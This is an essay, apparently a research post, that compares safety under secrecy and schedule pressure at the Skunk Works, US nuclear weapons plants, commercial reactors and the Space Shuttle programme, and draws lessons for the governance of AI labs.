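President Eisenhower approved the U-2 on 24 November 1954. He wanted photographs of Soviet bombers and missile sites, taken by civilians because he considered a military flight over the Soviet Union an act of war. The CIA signed a preliminary contract with Lockheed on 22 December. Johnson had promised an aircraft by the following August.

*The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013) describes how the CIA kept the work going before the two sides had signed a full contract. In February 1955 Richard Bissell, who ran the project for the agency, posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home. The CIA could spend this money with almost no outside accounting. The contract allowed $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, and Lockheed delivered them for $18,977,597, including $1.9 million in profit. This was about 16% under budget, although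 the price excluded the engines, which the Air Force supplied.

The U-2 first left the ground by accident, during a high-speed taxi test on 1 August 1955. On the first planned flight, three days later, Johnson told the test pilot, Tony LeVier, to land on the front wheels. LeVier had argued that the aircraft would bounce, and it did, five times. With a thunderstorm approaching, he touched down on the rear wheel first, as he had originally wanted, and landed almost perfectly. The official first flight followed on 8 August. Bell's competing design was not due until the spring of 1956.

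The U-2 had no commercial market, but Lockheed was still under intense pressure to build it quickly and to keep it light enough to fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. Lockheed built it to withstand the loads expected of a transport plane, well below the military standard. At its maximum altitude, only six knots separated the speed at which it would stall from the speed at which buffeting could tear off its wings or tail. Early models had no ejection seat, and because there was no two-seat version for almost 15 years, pilots had to train alone in the aircraft, with an instructor on the radio.

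The U-2 program's worst accident happened on 17 November 1955, when a transport aircraft taking staff to the secret test site in Nevada crashed and killed all 14 people aboard. Managers had chosen to fly workers in from Burbank each week because it would attract less attention, so secrecy played some part in exposing them to that risk. Crashes destroyed four U-2s in 1956 and killed three pilots. Two of the aircraft stalled near the ground, one broke up while climbing, and one broke up after an oxygen leak had impaired the pilot's judgment.

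Some of this danger came from meeting the customer's altitude requirement. An aircraft built to normal military strength would have flown lower, where Soviet fighters could have shot it down. The CIA knew about this tradeoff and, as a precaution, set stricter physical and mental tests for its pilots than the Air Force did for its U-2 pilots. Pedlow and Welzenbach credit those tests with a much lower accident rate among CIA pilots.

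### Were the loss rates high?

The A-12, the successor to the U-2, flew at more than three times the speed of sound. Lockheed built 15, including two that it modified to launch drones, and six of the 15 crashed.

| Date | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| May 1963 | Ice blocked a tube used to measure airspeed, and the aircraft stalled | 0 |
| July 1964 | Part of the flight controls froze on the approach to landing | 0 |
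| December 1965 | An electrician had crossed wires, which reversed the controls | 0 |
| July 1966 | A drone hit the aircraft that had just launched it | 1 |
| January 1967 | The pilot ejected but did not survive | 1 |
| June 1968 | The aircraft disappeared over the Pacific, probably after an engine failure | 1 |

The Air Force's version, the SR-71, seems at first to have a similar record. Accidents destroyed 12 of the 32 built, or 38%, compared with 40% of the A-12s. Enemy fire brought down none of either type.

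The share of a fleet that crashes is a poor measure of danger, though, because it doesn't account for how much the aircraft flew. The flying times that Robarge lists for each A-12 add up to about 5,081 hours, which gives 118 losses per 100,000 hours. The SR-71 fleet flew for roughly 53,000 hours and had about 22 losses per 100,000. By that measure the A-12 was five times as dangerous as the SR-71, which benefited from what Lockheed had learned from the A-12. The A-12 figure is also imprecise because it is based on only six crashes, and the same underlying risk could plausibly have produced anything from two to 13.

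To judge whether these rates are high, we would have to compare them with those of an aircraft that flew about as fast and as high, was equally new, and was built under ordinary military supervision. The closest match is probably the XB-70, an experimental Mach 3 bomber that North American Aviation built for the Air Force without hiding its existence. One of the two XB-70s crashed in 1966 after a fighter collided with it during a publicity flight for the company that made the engines, but one crash in about 250 flight hours is too few to establish a rate. Convair's B-58 bomber provides a larger sample, with 26 of 116 destroyed in accidents, but it flew at only Mach 2. These comparisons can't settle whether the Skunk Works built unusually dangerous aircraft for their time.

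In August 1965 John Parangosky, the CIA's senior officer on the project, feared that the A-12 would not be ready for its planned missions over East Asia, so he met Johnson. Johnson moved to the test site, increased supervision of the electrical group by 500% and tightened inspection. He wrote in his log that about a third of the problems came from "bum engineering". Yet in December an A-12 crashed within 30 seconds of take-off because an electrician had crossed wires. An independent inspector might well have caught the mistake, but Johnson's rules discouraged duplicate inspection.

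The August meeting is still good evidence that the customer was an effective check. Parangosky knew enough to recognise that the programme was in trouble, and Johnson could not ignore him. The pressure to meet a date unexpectedly led to more inspection.

The CIA was less successful at holding down the price of the A-12. Lockheed first quoted $96.6 million for 12 aircraft. By late 1961 officials had cut the order to ten and expected to pay more than $161 million, about twice as much per aircraft. They sent an experienced aeronautical engineer to work at Lockheed and monitor the programme, but kept paying. The contract let the two sides revise the price, and after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the US government had few other ways to photograph Soviet territory. This looks much like a soft budget constraint. The U-2 had the same rules and designer, so neither can explain why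 it came in under budget and the A-12 did not. The A-12 was much harder to build, and the government needed it too badly to threaten to cancel it.

### Project Suntan: the designer who changed his mind

Johnson's next proposal after the U-2 was an aircraft fuelled by liquid hydrogen. In early 1956 he offered the Air Force two prototypes that would fly at two and a half times the speed of sound, with the first in the air within 18 months. The Air Force, which had missed its chance to buy the original U-2, accepted quickly. It called the work Project Suntan and gave only about 25 people full access.

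Hydrogen carries a lot of energy for its weight but is bulky. According to NASA's *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959* (2023), Johnson apparently began to doubt the idea during the first six months of study. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could reach a target at least 2,800 kilometres away and return, but Johnson thought the limit was about 2,000 kilometres.

In mid-1957 the Secretary of the Air Force, James Douglas, visited Johnson and asked how much the design could improve. Johnson replied that it had practically no room for growth. The fuselage already held all the hydrogen it could, so extra fuel would add only about 3% to the range. Perry Pratt, chief engineer at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, expected fuel consumption to improve by no more than 5% or 6% over five years. Even with both gains, the range would increase from 2,000 kilometres to only about 2,180.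 Transporting enough liquid hydrogen to bases around the world was also a problem.

The Air Force officers managing Suntan disagreed with Johnson and fought to keep it going. In September 1957, the Air Force released only $32.3 million of an approved $95 million. The following month the officers cancelled development of Lockheed's aircraft, but they kept paying for the engine and commissioned new designs from other companies. Boeing proposed a much larger aircraft that would have reached targets 4,100 kilometres away, but nobody built it. The officers asked to end the project in February 1959.

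Johnson was therefore one of several people who helped end Suntan. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, disliked the idea of putting pilots in an aircraft full of hydrogen and wanted the money for other projects. Officials also doubted that the president would allow flights over the Soviet Union. Ralph Nunziato, one of the Air Force officers involved, thought the reasons were purely economic, since the next phase would have cost another $150 million.

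Nobody knows what Suntan cost, because the Air Force hid the spending by sending it through various channels. Several participants put the total at about $100 million, while the project manager, Norman Appold, believed it was closer to $250 million. NASA's history records a recovery of only $3 million after the aircraft was cancelled, or 3% of the lower estimate, although in a popular version of the story, repeated by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Lockheed returned most of the money. Some of the unrecovered money was useful later, because the hydrogen plants built for Suntan went on to supply the space programme.

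Johnson had less reason to finish a poor project than Dewatripont and Maskin's model assumes a project's head has. The Skunk Works had other aircraft to build, and by April 1958 it was designing what became the A-12. Lockheed had also negotiated a provisional contract that the two sides could reprice at the end, which limited its potential losses. Pratt & Whitney, by contrast, had accepted a fixed price and spent $17.1 million on the first phase to earn $15.3 million. More importantly, Johnson expected to sell to the same few officials again. If he had delivered an aircraft that couldn't reach its targets, they would have found out on its first missions.

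The Air Force's managers, by contrast, worked only on Suntan and were spending the government's money. Their behaviour was closer to what the model predicts, even though they supervised the contractor. They may also have believed that hydrogen aircraft would work, and Boeing's design gave them some reason to. But John Seaberg, who had managed those later design studies, had come to agree with Johnson by 1974.

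A straight-shot AI lab would find it harder than Johnson did to admit failure early. Its founders have promised investors a single result, and they have no second project or returning customer to make the admission worthwhile.

### People outside the wall

Hydrogen also created a hazard that the Skunk Works' neighbours knew nothing about. Johnson's team tested tanks and pipes in an old bomb shelter less than a kilometre from the runways of Burbank airport. The engineers fitted hydrogen detectors and explosion-proof wiring. They tried 61 times to make hydrogen explode and succeeded only twice, when they mixed it with oxygen. Hydrogen caused no accidents in three years of work.

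The project had one narrow escape. At about two o'clock one morning, an oven built partly of wood to save money caught fire near 2,000 litres of liquid hydrogen. Staff could not call the fire department because the project was secret. Ben Rich, the engineer in charge of hydrogen, decided to pour the fuel onto the ground, and about two dozen people stood up to their necks in freezing fog. The hydrogen did not ignite. The Air Force's experts were no help, and the firefighters who could have helped did not know the site held hydrogen.

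Officials also tried to avoid questions from outsiders. When a retired colonel working in civil defence in Florida feared that the Suntan plant near his community was making hydrogen bombs, security officials travelled from Washington to persuade him to keep quiet. Managers paid nearly $5,000 for the damage when a bus scraped a crate containing part of an A-12, to prevent an insurance or legal inquiry. After the first A-12 crash, officials told the press that a different aircraft had come down and had witnesses sign secrecy agreements.

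Secrecy did more lasting harm to workers who wanted to know why they were ill. In the late 1980s, workers at Lockheed's Burbank plants blamed illnesses on chemicals and composite materials used in aircraft, including the F-117 stealth fighter, then secret. Some said that security rules prevented them from telling their doctors what they had handled. Despite the secrecy, the federal workplace safety agency was able to inspect the plants and publish its findings, and in 1989 it proposed fining Lockheed more than $1 million. The cause of the illnesses remained in dispute through years of litigation.

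The Skunk Works had tested the U-2 and A-12 at Groom Lake, a site in Nevada. In 1994, several former workers at the site and the widows of two others sued under a federal waste law, alleging that people there had burned hazardous waste in open pits. They sought to enforce the law's rules and to learn what the workers had breathed in. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the site after the suits began, but the government kept the results secret. In 1995 President Clinton exempted the site from any duty under the law to disclose classified information.

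The case, *Kasza v. Browner*, ended in a federal appeals court in 1998. The government relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. The judges accepted that the workers' claims could not go ahead without such evidence and upheld the dismissal. The court did not decide whether anyone had burned toxic waste or whether it had made the workers ill. Inspectors had been able to visit Groom Lake, but the people with the most reason to want an answer could not get one. The same problem arose in the nuclear weapons programme.

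The CIA could hold Lockheed to account in place of a market on matters that affected its own missions. It employed people who could judge an aircraft, it could place an engineer in the factory, and it lost pilots and photographs when something failed. It had no comparable stake in the health of Lockheed's workers in Burbank, and it wanted secrecy at least as much as Lockheed did. A defence ministry that was an AI lab's only customer might behave the same way.

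## Nuclear weapons plants and commercial reactors: a similar hazard with and without customers

The Skunk Works had a separate customer that could judge its aircraft. In the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, the US government was owner, customer and safety inspector at once. After the war, the government kept running weapons plants that sold nothing, while private companies began building reactors to sell electricity. Both the plants and the reactors held radioactive material that could harm people many miles away, so they are a better test of insulation from revenue than a telephone laboratory or an aircraft workshop.

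### The Manhattan Project

The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and had a bomb in less than three years. Offenhauer (2009) explains in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* that the army hired companies to run its plants. The main sites were a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico; uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; and plutonium production reactors at Hanford, Washington. Nobody outside the project oversaw its safety. Its leaders passed on what the scientists knew about radiation, relied on the contractors for ordinary industrial safety, and left people in the plants to use their own judgment.

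Some of the safety work was careful. Hanford had its own radiation specialists, and a secret research programme studied the plant's effects on its surroundings, including salmon in the Columbia River. But security took priority over safety. Du Pont, which ran Hanford, proposed a practice evacuation. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, refused because it "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project". The 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed to investigate secret radiation research, describes the exchange.

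Groves also divided information so that most workers knew only what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing how little of it, dissolved in water, could start a chain reaction. Because they didn't know about the danger, they couldn't ask about it. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed it, and Feynman had to persuade the army to let him explain it to them.

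The scientists at Los Alamos understood the danger and were still careless. To find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, they surrounded a plutonium core by hand with material that reflected escaping neutrons back into it, bringing it closer to the critical point. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice* (2014) describes how Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose on 21 August 1945, while working alone late at night. Exactly nine months later, two hemispheres slipped together in front of Louis Slotin. According to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, he pushed them apart with his hands almost at once, which stopped the reaction. He died, and two colleagues received heavy doses.

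The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) gives the same cause for both accidents, "hand stacking reflector". The laboratory switched to remote control only after Slotin's death. Wartime haste explains why the scientists began working by hand, but Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. The laboratory kept working by hand for nine more months, despite Daghlian's death and with no sales to lose by stopping.

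The project as a whole also continued after its original reason had gone, which suggests that an insulated project can keep racing after its rival has dropped out. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up the attempt. In 1985 he wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan sooner. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan clear terms. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

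### Plants that regulated themselves

In 1946 Congress gave the weapons plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made it responsible for both running them and regulating their safety. The commission spent 70% of its money on weapons development in its first 15 years. It appointed expert panels to advise it on safety but could ignore them.

The people running the weapons programme sometimes followed the advice of its panels. During the war, Hanford's chimneys had released large amounts of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. One of the first panels concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", and by 1949 the plant's daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. No customer, court or outside inspector had forced the change. This is good evidence that people running an insulated programme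 can make it much safer when they choose to.

Officials did not always act on such warnings. In 1948 another panel warned that storing radioactive waste in tanks and burial grounds, if continued for decades, "presents the gravest of problems". In 1989 the weapons plants still held millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in tanks. Staff could reduce iodine emissions by waiting longer before processing the fuel and by filtering the exhaust. Dealing with the waste would have cost far more and competed with weapons production, and most of the harm from delay would come after the officials in charge had left office.

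Hanford's neighbours could not press for either improvement because they didn't know what the plant released. ACHRE quotes a biologist whom security agents took to nearby farms in 1946 to measure iodine in livestock. The agents introduced him as a Department of Agriculture expert testing a new way to assess the animals' health. He held his instrument over the animals' thyroids when the farmers weren't looking.

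### The Green Run

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test and wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, so the Air Force hoped to find them by sampling the air. Its practice flights at Hanford had been disappointing because the plant's emissions had fallen so much that instruments could detect them no more than two miles away.

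The Air Force, the commission and General Electric, by then the contractor at Hanford, therefore agreed to raise the plant's emissions for one night. Staff normally let spent fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. This time they waited only 16 days, and the "green", or uncooled, fuel gave the Green Run its name. The radioactive iodine in the fuel halves every eight days, so a quarter remains after 16 days but only about one part in 2,400 after 90. The fuel therefore held roughly 600 times as much iodine as usual. Staff also left off the scrubbers that normally removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. Together, the two changes made the release about 6,000 times larger than the same fuel would normally have produced.

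On 3 December 1949, about 8,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine went up the chimney. The plan had called for weather that would keep the gases off the ground near the plant, but Jack Healy, the health physicist in charge, went ahead without it. The cloud hung over the area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the long-term permissible level at the time, and the monitoring equipment became so contaminated that staff struggled to distinguish its radioactivity from that in the environment.

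Herbert Parker, the manager at Hanford, called the risk "negligible" but reported that the plant's radiation specialists would resist repeating the test. ACHRE also judged that the effects on public health were quite limited. But the planners couldn't have known that, because scientists had not yet discovered that people take in most of this iodine through milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. The test may not have been much use, since a secret 1952 report on detecting foreign nuclear activity mentioned it only in a list of times staff had used a certain instrument.

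The public learned of the Green Run 36 years later. In 1986, according to ACHRE, activists asked the Department of Energy for Hanford's early records and found references to the release among 19,000 pages. Later searches found several hundred other secret releases at various sites between 1944 and the 1960s. Routine operations had often put the public at greater risk than the deliberate releases. Between 1944 and 1947, Hanford's rushed plutonium production released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, more than 80 times as much as the Green Run.

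### Secrets kept to avoid lawsuits

Officials had a military reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, since the Soviet Union might have learned to disguise its plants. They had no such reason for other secrets. *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1947 memo in which the commission ordered staff to classify documents about experiments on people that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

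ACHRE found that commission officials told the public they kept secrets only for national security, while among themselves they cited public relations and legal liability. It also reported that the classification guidelines protected the government's "prestige". In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Hanford published no figures on contaminated fish for many years, partly because the figures could have revealed how much plutonium it made and partly because of how the public would react.

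Secrecy also kept other people from getting information they could have used to protect themselves. In the 1940s, government researchers injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness*, the resulting report became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971.

From about 1950, officials very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people, and the committee accepted that some secrecy was justified. But it judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more harm to individuals, communities and the government than the radiation had done physically, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). Many people near Hanford no longer believed official statements about radiation, including reassuring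 ones that might have been true.

An AI lab has no power to classify documents, but it has the same motive to hide embarrassing results, and a government that became its main customer could give it that power.

### How outsiders finally got in

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating commercial reactors, and the weapons plants eventually went to the Department of Energy. *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, pointed out that the department's nuclear sites were exempt from NRC oversight.

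The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 made that exemption harder to defend. The National Academies' *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* records that the Secretary of Energy asked for an independent review of 11 of the department's larger reactors. The review committee, which had experience of commercial and naval reactors, reported first on the four reactors that made material for bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), it found that the department had failed to assure their safety and could not rule out a severe accident. Neither the department nor its contractors fully understood how the reactors would behave in such an accident, or whether the safety systems could cope.

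A congressional panel reached a similar view that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported complaints that the department was essentially regulating itself and allowed shortcuts that commercial plants could not take. Contractors' fees also rewarded production over safety. This is the multitask problem in a programme with no customers, where the measured work was plutonium production.

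Outside reviewers did not always tell the public everything they knew. When the Academy studied five of the department's research reactors, it criticised "fragmented" oversight and ageing parts. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported that the Academy had been much harsher in private meetings with reactor officials.

In 1988 the Department of Energy stopped making tritium, a bomb ingredient, at its Savannah River plant in South Carolina for safety reasons. Time's *Environment Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* describes a second shutdown within two months, at a plutonium plant in Colorado where three people had been exposed to radioactive material. FBI agents raided the Colorado plant the following year, looking for evidence that it had broken environmental rules. By late 1989 all the major production plants had stopped.

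Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Some lawmakers had warned that full regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament", so the board's five experts could not fine a plant or order it to close. They could investigate, demand documents, hold public hearings and send formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who could reject them but had to respond. Offenhauer found that the department accepted every recommendation over the next 20 years. The board may have achieved this partly by recommending only what it expected the department to accept, but the record suggests that an outside check can work without the power to close a plant, provided its members understand the technology and can force a public answer.

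Congress did not give the weapons plants an independent overseer until the Cold War was easing and the country needed fewer new weapons. The plants had operated without one for four decades, while production seemed most urgent and they were under the most pressure to cut corners.

### What commercial reactors had to face

Commercial nuclear power began under the same agency. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors but required a licence for each, a rule it did not apply to weapons plants. At first this made little difference, because experts judged both kinds of plant case by case, without clear standards. But licensing forced the commission to write down what it considered safe, hire staff to check compliance, and let the public request hearings and comment on proposed rules.

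The commission's reactor safety committee let the large military reactors operate without containment buildings, relying on distance from towns and filtered ventilation. It later called for containment around commercial reactors. Advice from much the same experts led to stricter protection where a private owner needed permission to operate.

Owners also needed insurance, although Congress limited their liability for an accident because utilities had been reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each owner had to buy $60 million of private cover for every reactor, the most insurers would sell, and the government added up to $500 million. By 1987 the required cover had risen to about $660 million (Dubin and Rothwell, *Preparing for the Improbable*, 1987). A major accident could cost far more. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015),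 a statistical study of nuclear accidents, observes that taxpayers or society at large usually pay, rather than the operators.

None of this prevented the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a commercial reactor partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards, plants acquired full-scale control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and models for finding the most likely ways an accident could happen. The companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff, some from rival companies, to inspect each plant. It gives its ratings to company executives but does not publish them. The owners had a selfish reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the NRC against all of them.

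There is some evidence that scrutiny of this kind works. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. But counts of reported events can also depend on how fully plants report them. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care. If closer scrutiny also leads American plants to report more, the link in *Uranium Triangle* is more convincing, because the extra reports would have weakened it. Still, the companies that went through long reviews may have differed in ways the study could not measure.

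Licensing could also fail. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, accused the NRC of letting commercial reactors run for years with known safety flaws and argued that the industry had captured its regulator.

### Is the comparison fair?

Commercial reactors were probably safer than the weapons plants by the 1980s, but customers may have had little to do with it. Hanford's first reactors were built during World War II, when designers knew much less and had only months to work. Most commercial reactors were newer and had better built-in protection. Weapons plants also did things that no power company did, such as dissolving spent fuel, machining plutonium, and handling explosives beside nuclear material. We would expect weapons plants to have more accidents even if both kinds of facility had the same managers and rules.

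Like the weapons plants, Admiral Hyman Rickover's US Navy programme had government money and no paying customers. Yet the programme, which built reactors for submarines and ships, became known for rigorous testing, thorough training and strict adherence to written standards. The early commercial industry borrowed heavily from its methods. A lack of sales therefore can't by itself explain the weapons plants' poor record. Sailors lived beside Rickover's reactors, and the Navy could lose a ship if one broke down at sea, which gave him a reason to be strict that the managers at Hanford lacked.

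Unlike the weapons plants, the commercial plants had customers, licences, insurers and public hearings. Comparing the two groups cannot show which of these mattered, or whether customers helped at all. To find out, we need reactors that came to depend more on sales while everything else stayed much the same.

### When American reactors went to market

Something close to that happened from the late 1990s. Until then, regulated utilities ran American nuclear plants, and state regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover the utilities' approved costs. A utility that ran a reactor badly could often pass much of the expense on to its customers, who could not easily go elsewhere. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's 103 reactors went to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners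 would cut corners on safety.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested this by comparing reactors that were sold with reactors that stayed under price regulation. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. As an invented example, suppose the sold reactors went from 2 safety events a year to 1, while the others went from 1.8 to 1.2. The 0.6 drop in the second group is attributed to the general trend, so only the remaining 0.4 of the sold reactors' drop is attributed to the sale. The method is valid if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman also controlled for differences in technology and size.

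Meltdowns are too rare for a study of this kind to measure their risk directly, so Hausman used four signs of trouble that occur more often. Each of them can change for reasons other than safety.

| Measure | What it records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | The number of hours the reactor runs |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | How readily staff report small ones |
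| Escalated enforcement | The regulator's action against more serious violations | How strict the inspectors are |
| Radiation exposure | Doses received by workers | The length of shutdowns, when staff do much of the work near radioactive parts |

All four fell at the sold plants relative to the others. Hausman called the estimates noisy, since unsafe events are rare, but found similar results under several versions of the analysis. Hausman cautiously concluded that safety had not deteriorated and had, if anything, improved.

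The improvement now looks doubtful. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors of data and method in research on initiating events, and the effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Half of the sales had happened by 2001, so a real benefit from new ownership should probably not depend on two years so much later. They did not examine the other three measures, and they did not find that safety had got worse.

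Even a perfect count of small events would be a poor measure of the risk of disaster. Suppose the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 each year. Fifty reactors running for ten years would have an expected 0.05 such accidents. If the new owners had doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.1, and probably nobody would have noticed.

The effect on output was much clearer. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that operating performance rose by 10%, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. In an earlier working paper, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. Other summaries, including Hausman's, put the gain at 10 percentage points, which would be slightly larger. Running for longer gave the reactors more opportunity to malfunction, so a steady number of events would have meant fewer per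 hour of operation.

Ownership also became more concentrated, with three companies holding about a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company with a dozen reactors can learn from each of them and move its best managers between them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the owners' greater experience rather than their dependence on sales.

### Why dependence on sales need not have harmed safety

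A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops earning money. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011) put the profit from each extra hour of operation at about $120,000, or nearly $2.9 million a day. Suppose a $5 million repair would prevent a 10% chance of a 60-day shutdown. The shutdown would cost about $173 million, so an owner who bears the whole loss would pay for the repair, because avoiding the risk is worth about $17 million. A regulated utility that could pass 80% of the loss to its customers would save only about $3.5 million, less than the repair costs, so it might not make the repair.

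In this respect the regulated utility had the softer budget constraint, and competition hardened it. Hausman offered a similar explanation, but warned that the explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner could save money by running a faulty reactor until it broke.

The incentive to prevent catastrophes is also much weaker. Another $5 million repair might remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident causing $100 billion of damage. The repair would be worth $10 million to society, but only $300,000 to the owner if the law and bankruptcy limit the owner's loss to $3 billion, including the plant. Market pressure encourages owners to prevent faults that interrupt sales, but only regulation gives them enough reason to prevent the worst accidents.

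Safety and revenue can also conflict, because shutting down a reactor for inspection interrupts sales. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut it down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but agreed to let it run until February. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

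People who want AI labs to operate like nuclear plants would need to copy much more than the sale of a product. An American AI company does not need a licence to train or run a model, and no inspector works permanently on its premises. Reactors also change slowly, so their operators have decades of experience with the same faults, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months. A rival's new reactor gives a nuclear company little reason to hurry, since its own electricity is as useful as before, but an AI company can lose customers the week a competitor releases something better.

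An AI fault that harms only strangers, or that occurs during internal use, may not interrupt sales. Hausman also warned that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs because it had no future profits to protect. A start-up could reason the same way if it is about to run out of money, or if it expects that whichever company builds superintelligence first will win everything.

A lab with no sales would lose no revenue by stopping for an inspection, which is an advantage over the owner of Davis-Besse. The weapons plants had that advantage for forty years but seldom used it, because the government wanted plutonium as much as customers want electricity.

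## The Space Shuttle and the airlines: schedule pressure and profit pressure

NASA also runs on government money. It lost two Space Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard, and official inquiries reconstructed the decisions behind both accidents in detail. If pressure to hurry came only from sales, NASA's managers should have felt little of it, because Congress paid for most of the Shuttle programme whether or not flights left on time.

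### A spacecraft justified by its flight rate

In the early 1970s NASA had to persuade Congress and the White House to pay for the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, and argued that it would make reaching orbit cheap. Economists at the consultancy Mathematica, whose analysis NASA relied on, found that the Shuttle would pay for itself only if it flew about 25 to 30 times a year. Much of the cost was for staff and facilities that NASA had to pay for however rarely the Shuttle flew. In an invented example, a programme that costs $3 billion a year plus $50 million a flight would cost $110 million per flight at 50 flights a year and $383 million per flight at nine.

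The gap between the shuttle's promised and actual performance became clear after the Challenger accident, when President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The figures below come from its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

| Flights a year | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| About 52 | An early NASA plan for a mission a week |
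| 24 | NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 |
| 15 | The schedule for 1986 |
| 12 to 15 | The most for which NASA's two simulators could train crews |
| 9 | Missions in 1985 |

Even nine flights strained NASA. Many contract staff at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious incident with liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch on 6 January 1986. Budget cuts also took $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers wanted for spare parts and other logistics. Before Challenger's last flight, technicians had to take from other Shuttles 45 of the roughly 300 parts it needed.

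NASA launched satellites for some companies, and the commission found that its commitments to these customers added to the pressure to fly on time. One customer's request for a later date led to major changes on four flights. But NASA did not depend on those customers to survive, and some of the haste had other causes. NASA planned to launch two science probes in May 1986 using Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile fuel that would ride in the Shuttle's cargo bay. If it missed the date, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. Officials granted several safety waivers and left out improvements planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements.

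### The decision to launch Challenger

The Shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise that the joint was faulty, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. A flight in April 1985 damaged a backup seal, which meant that the main seal had failed. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) reports that managers then regularly waived the constraint.

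On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA on a call not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They had found the worst leakage past a seal after that launch. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, attacked the reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning.

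The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. NASA did not depend on sales, but its supplier did, so commercial pressure could still affect the decision.

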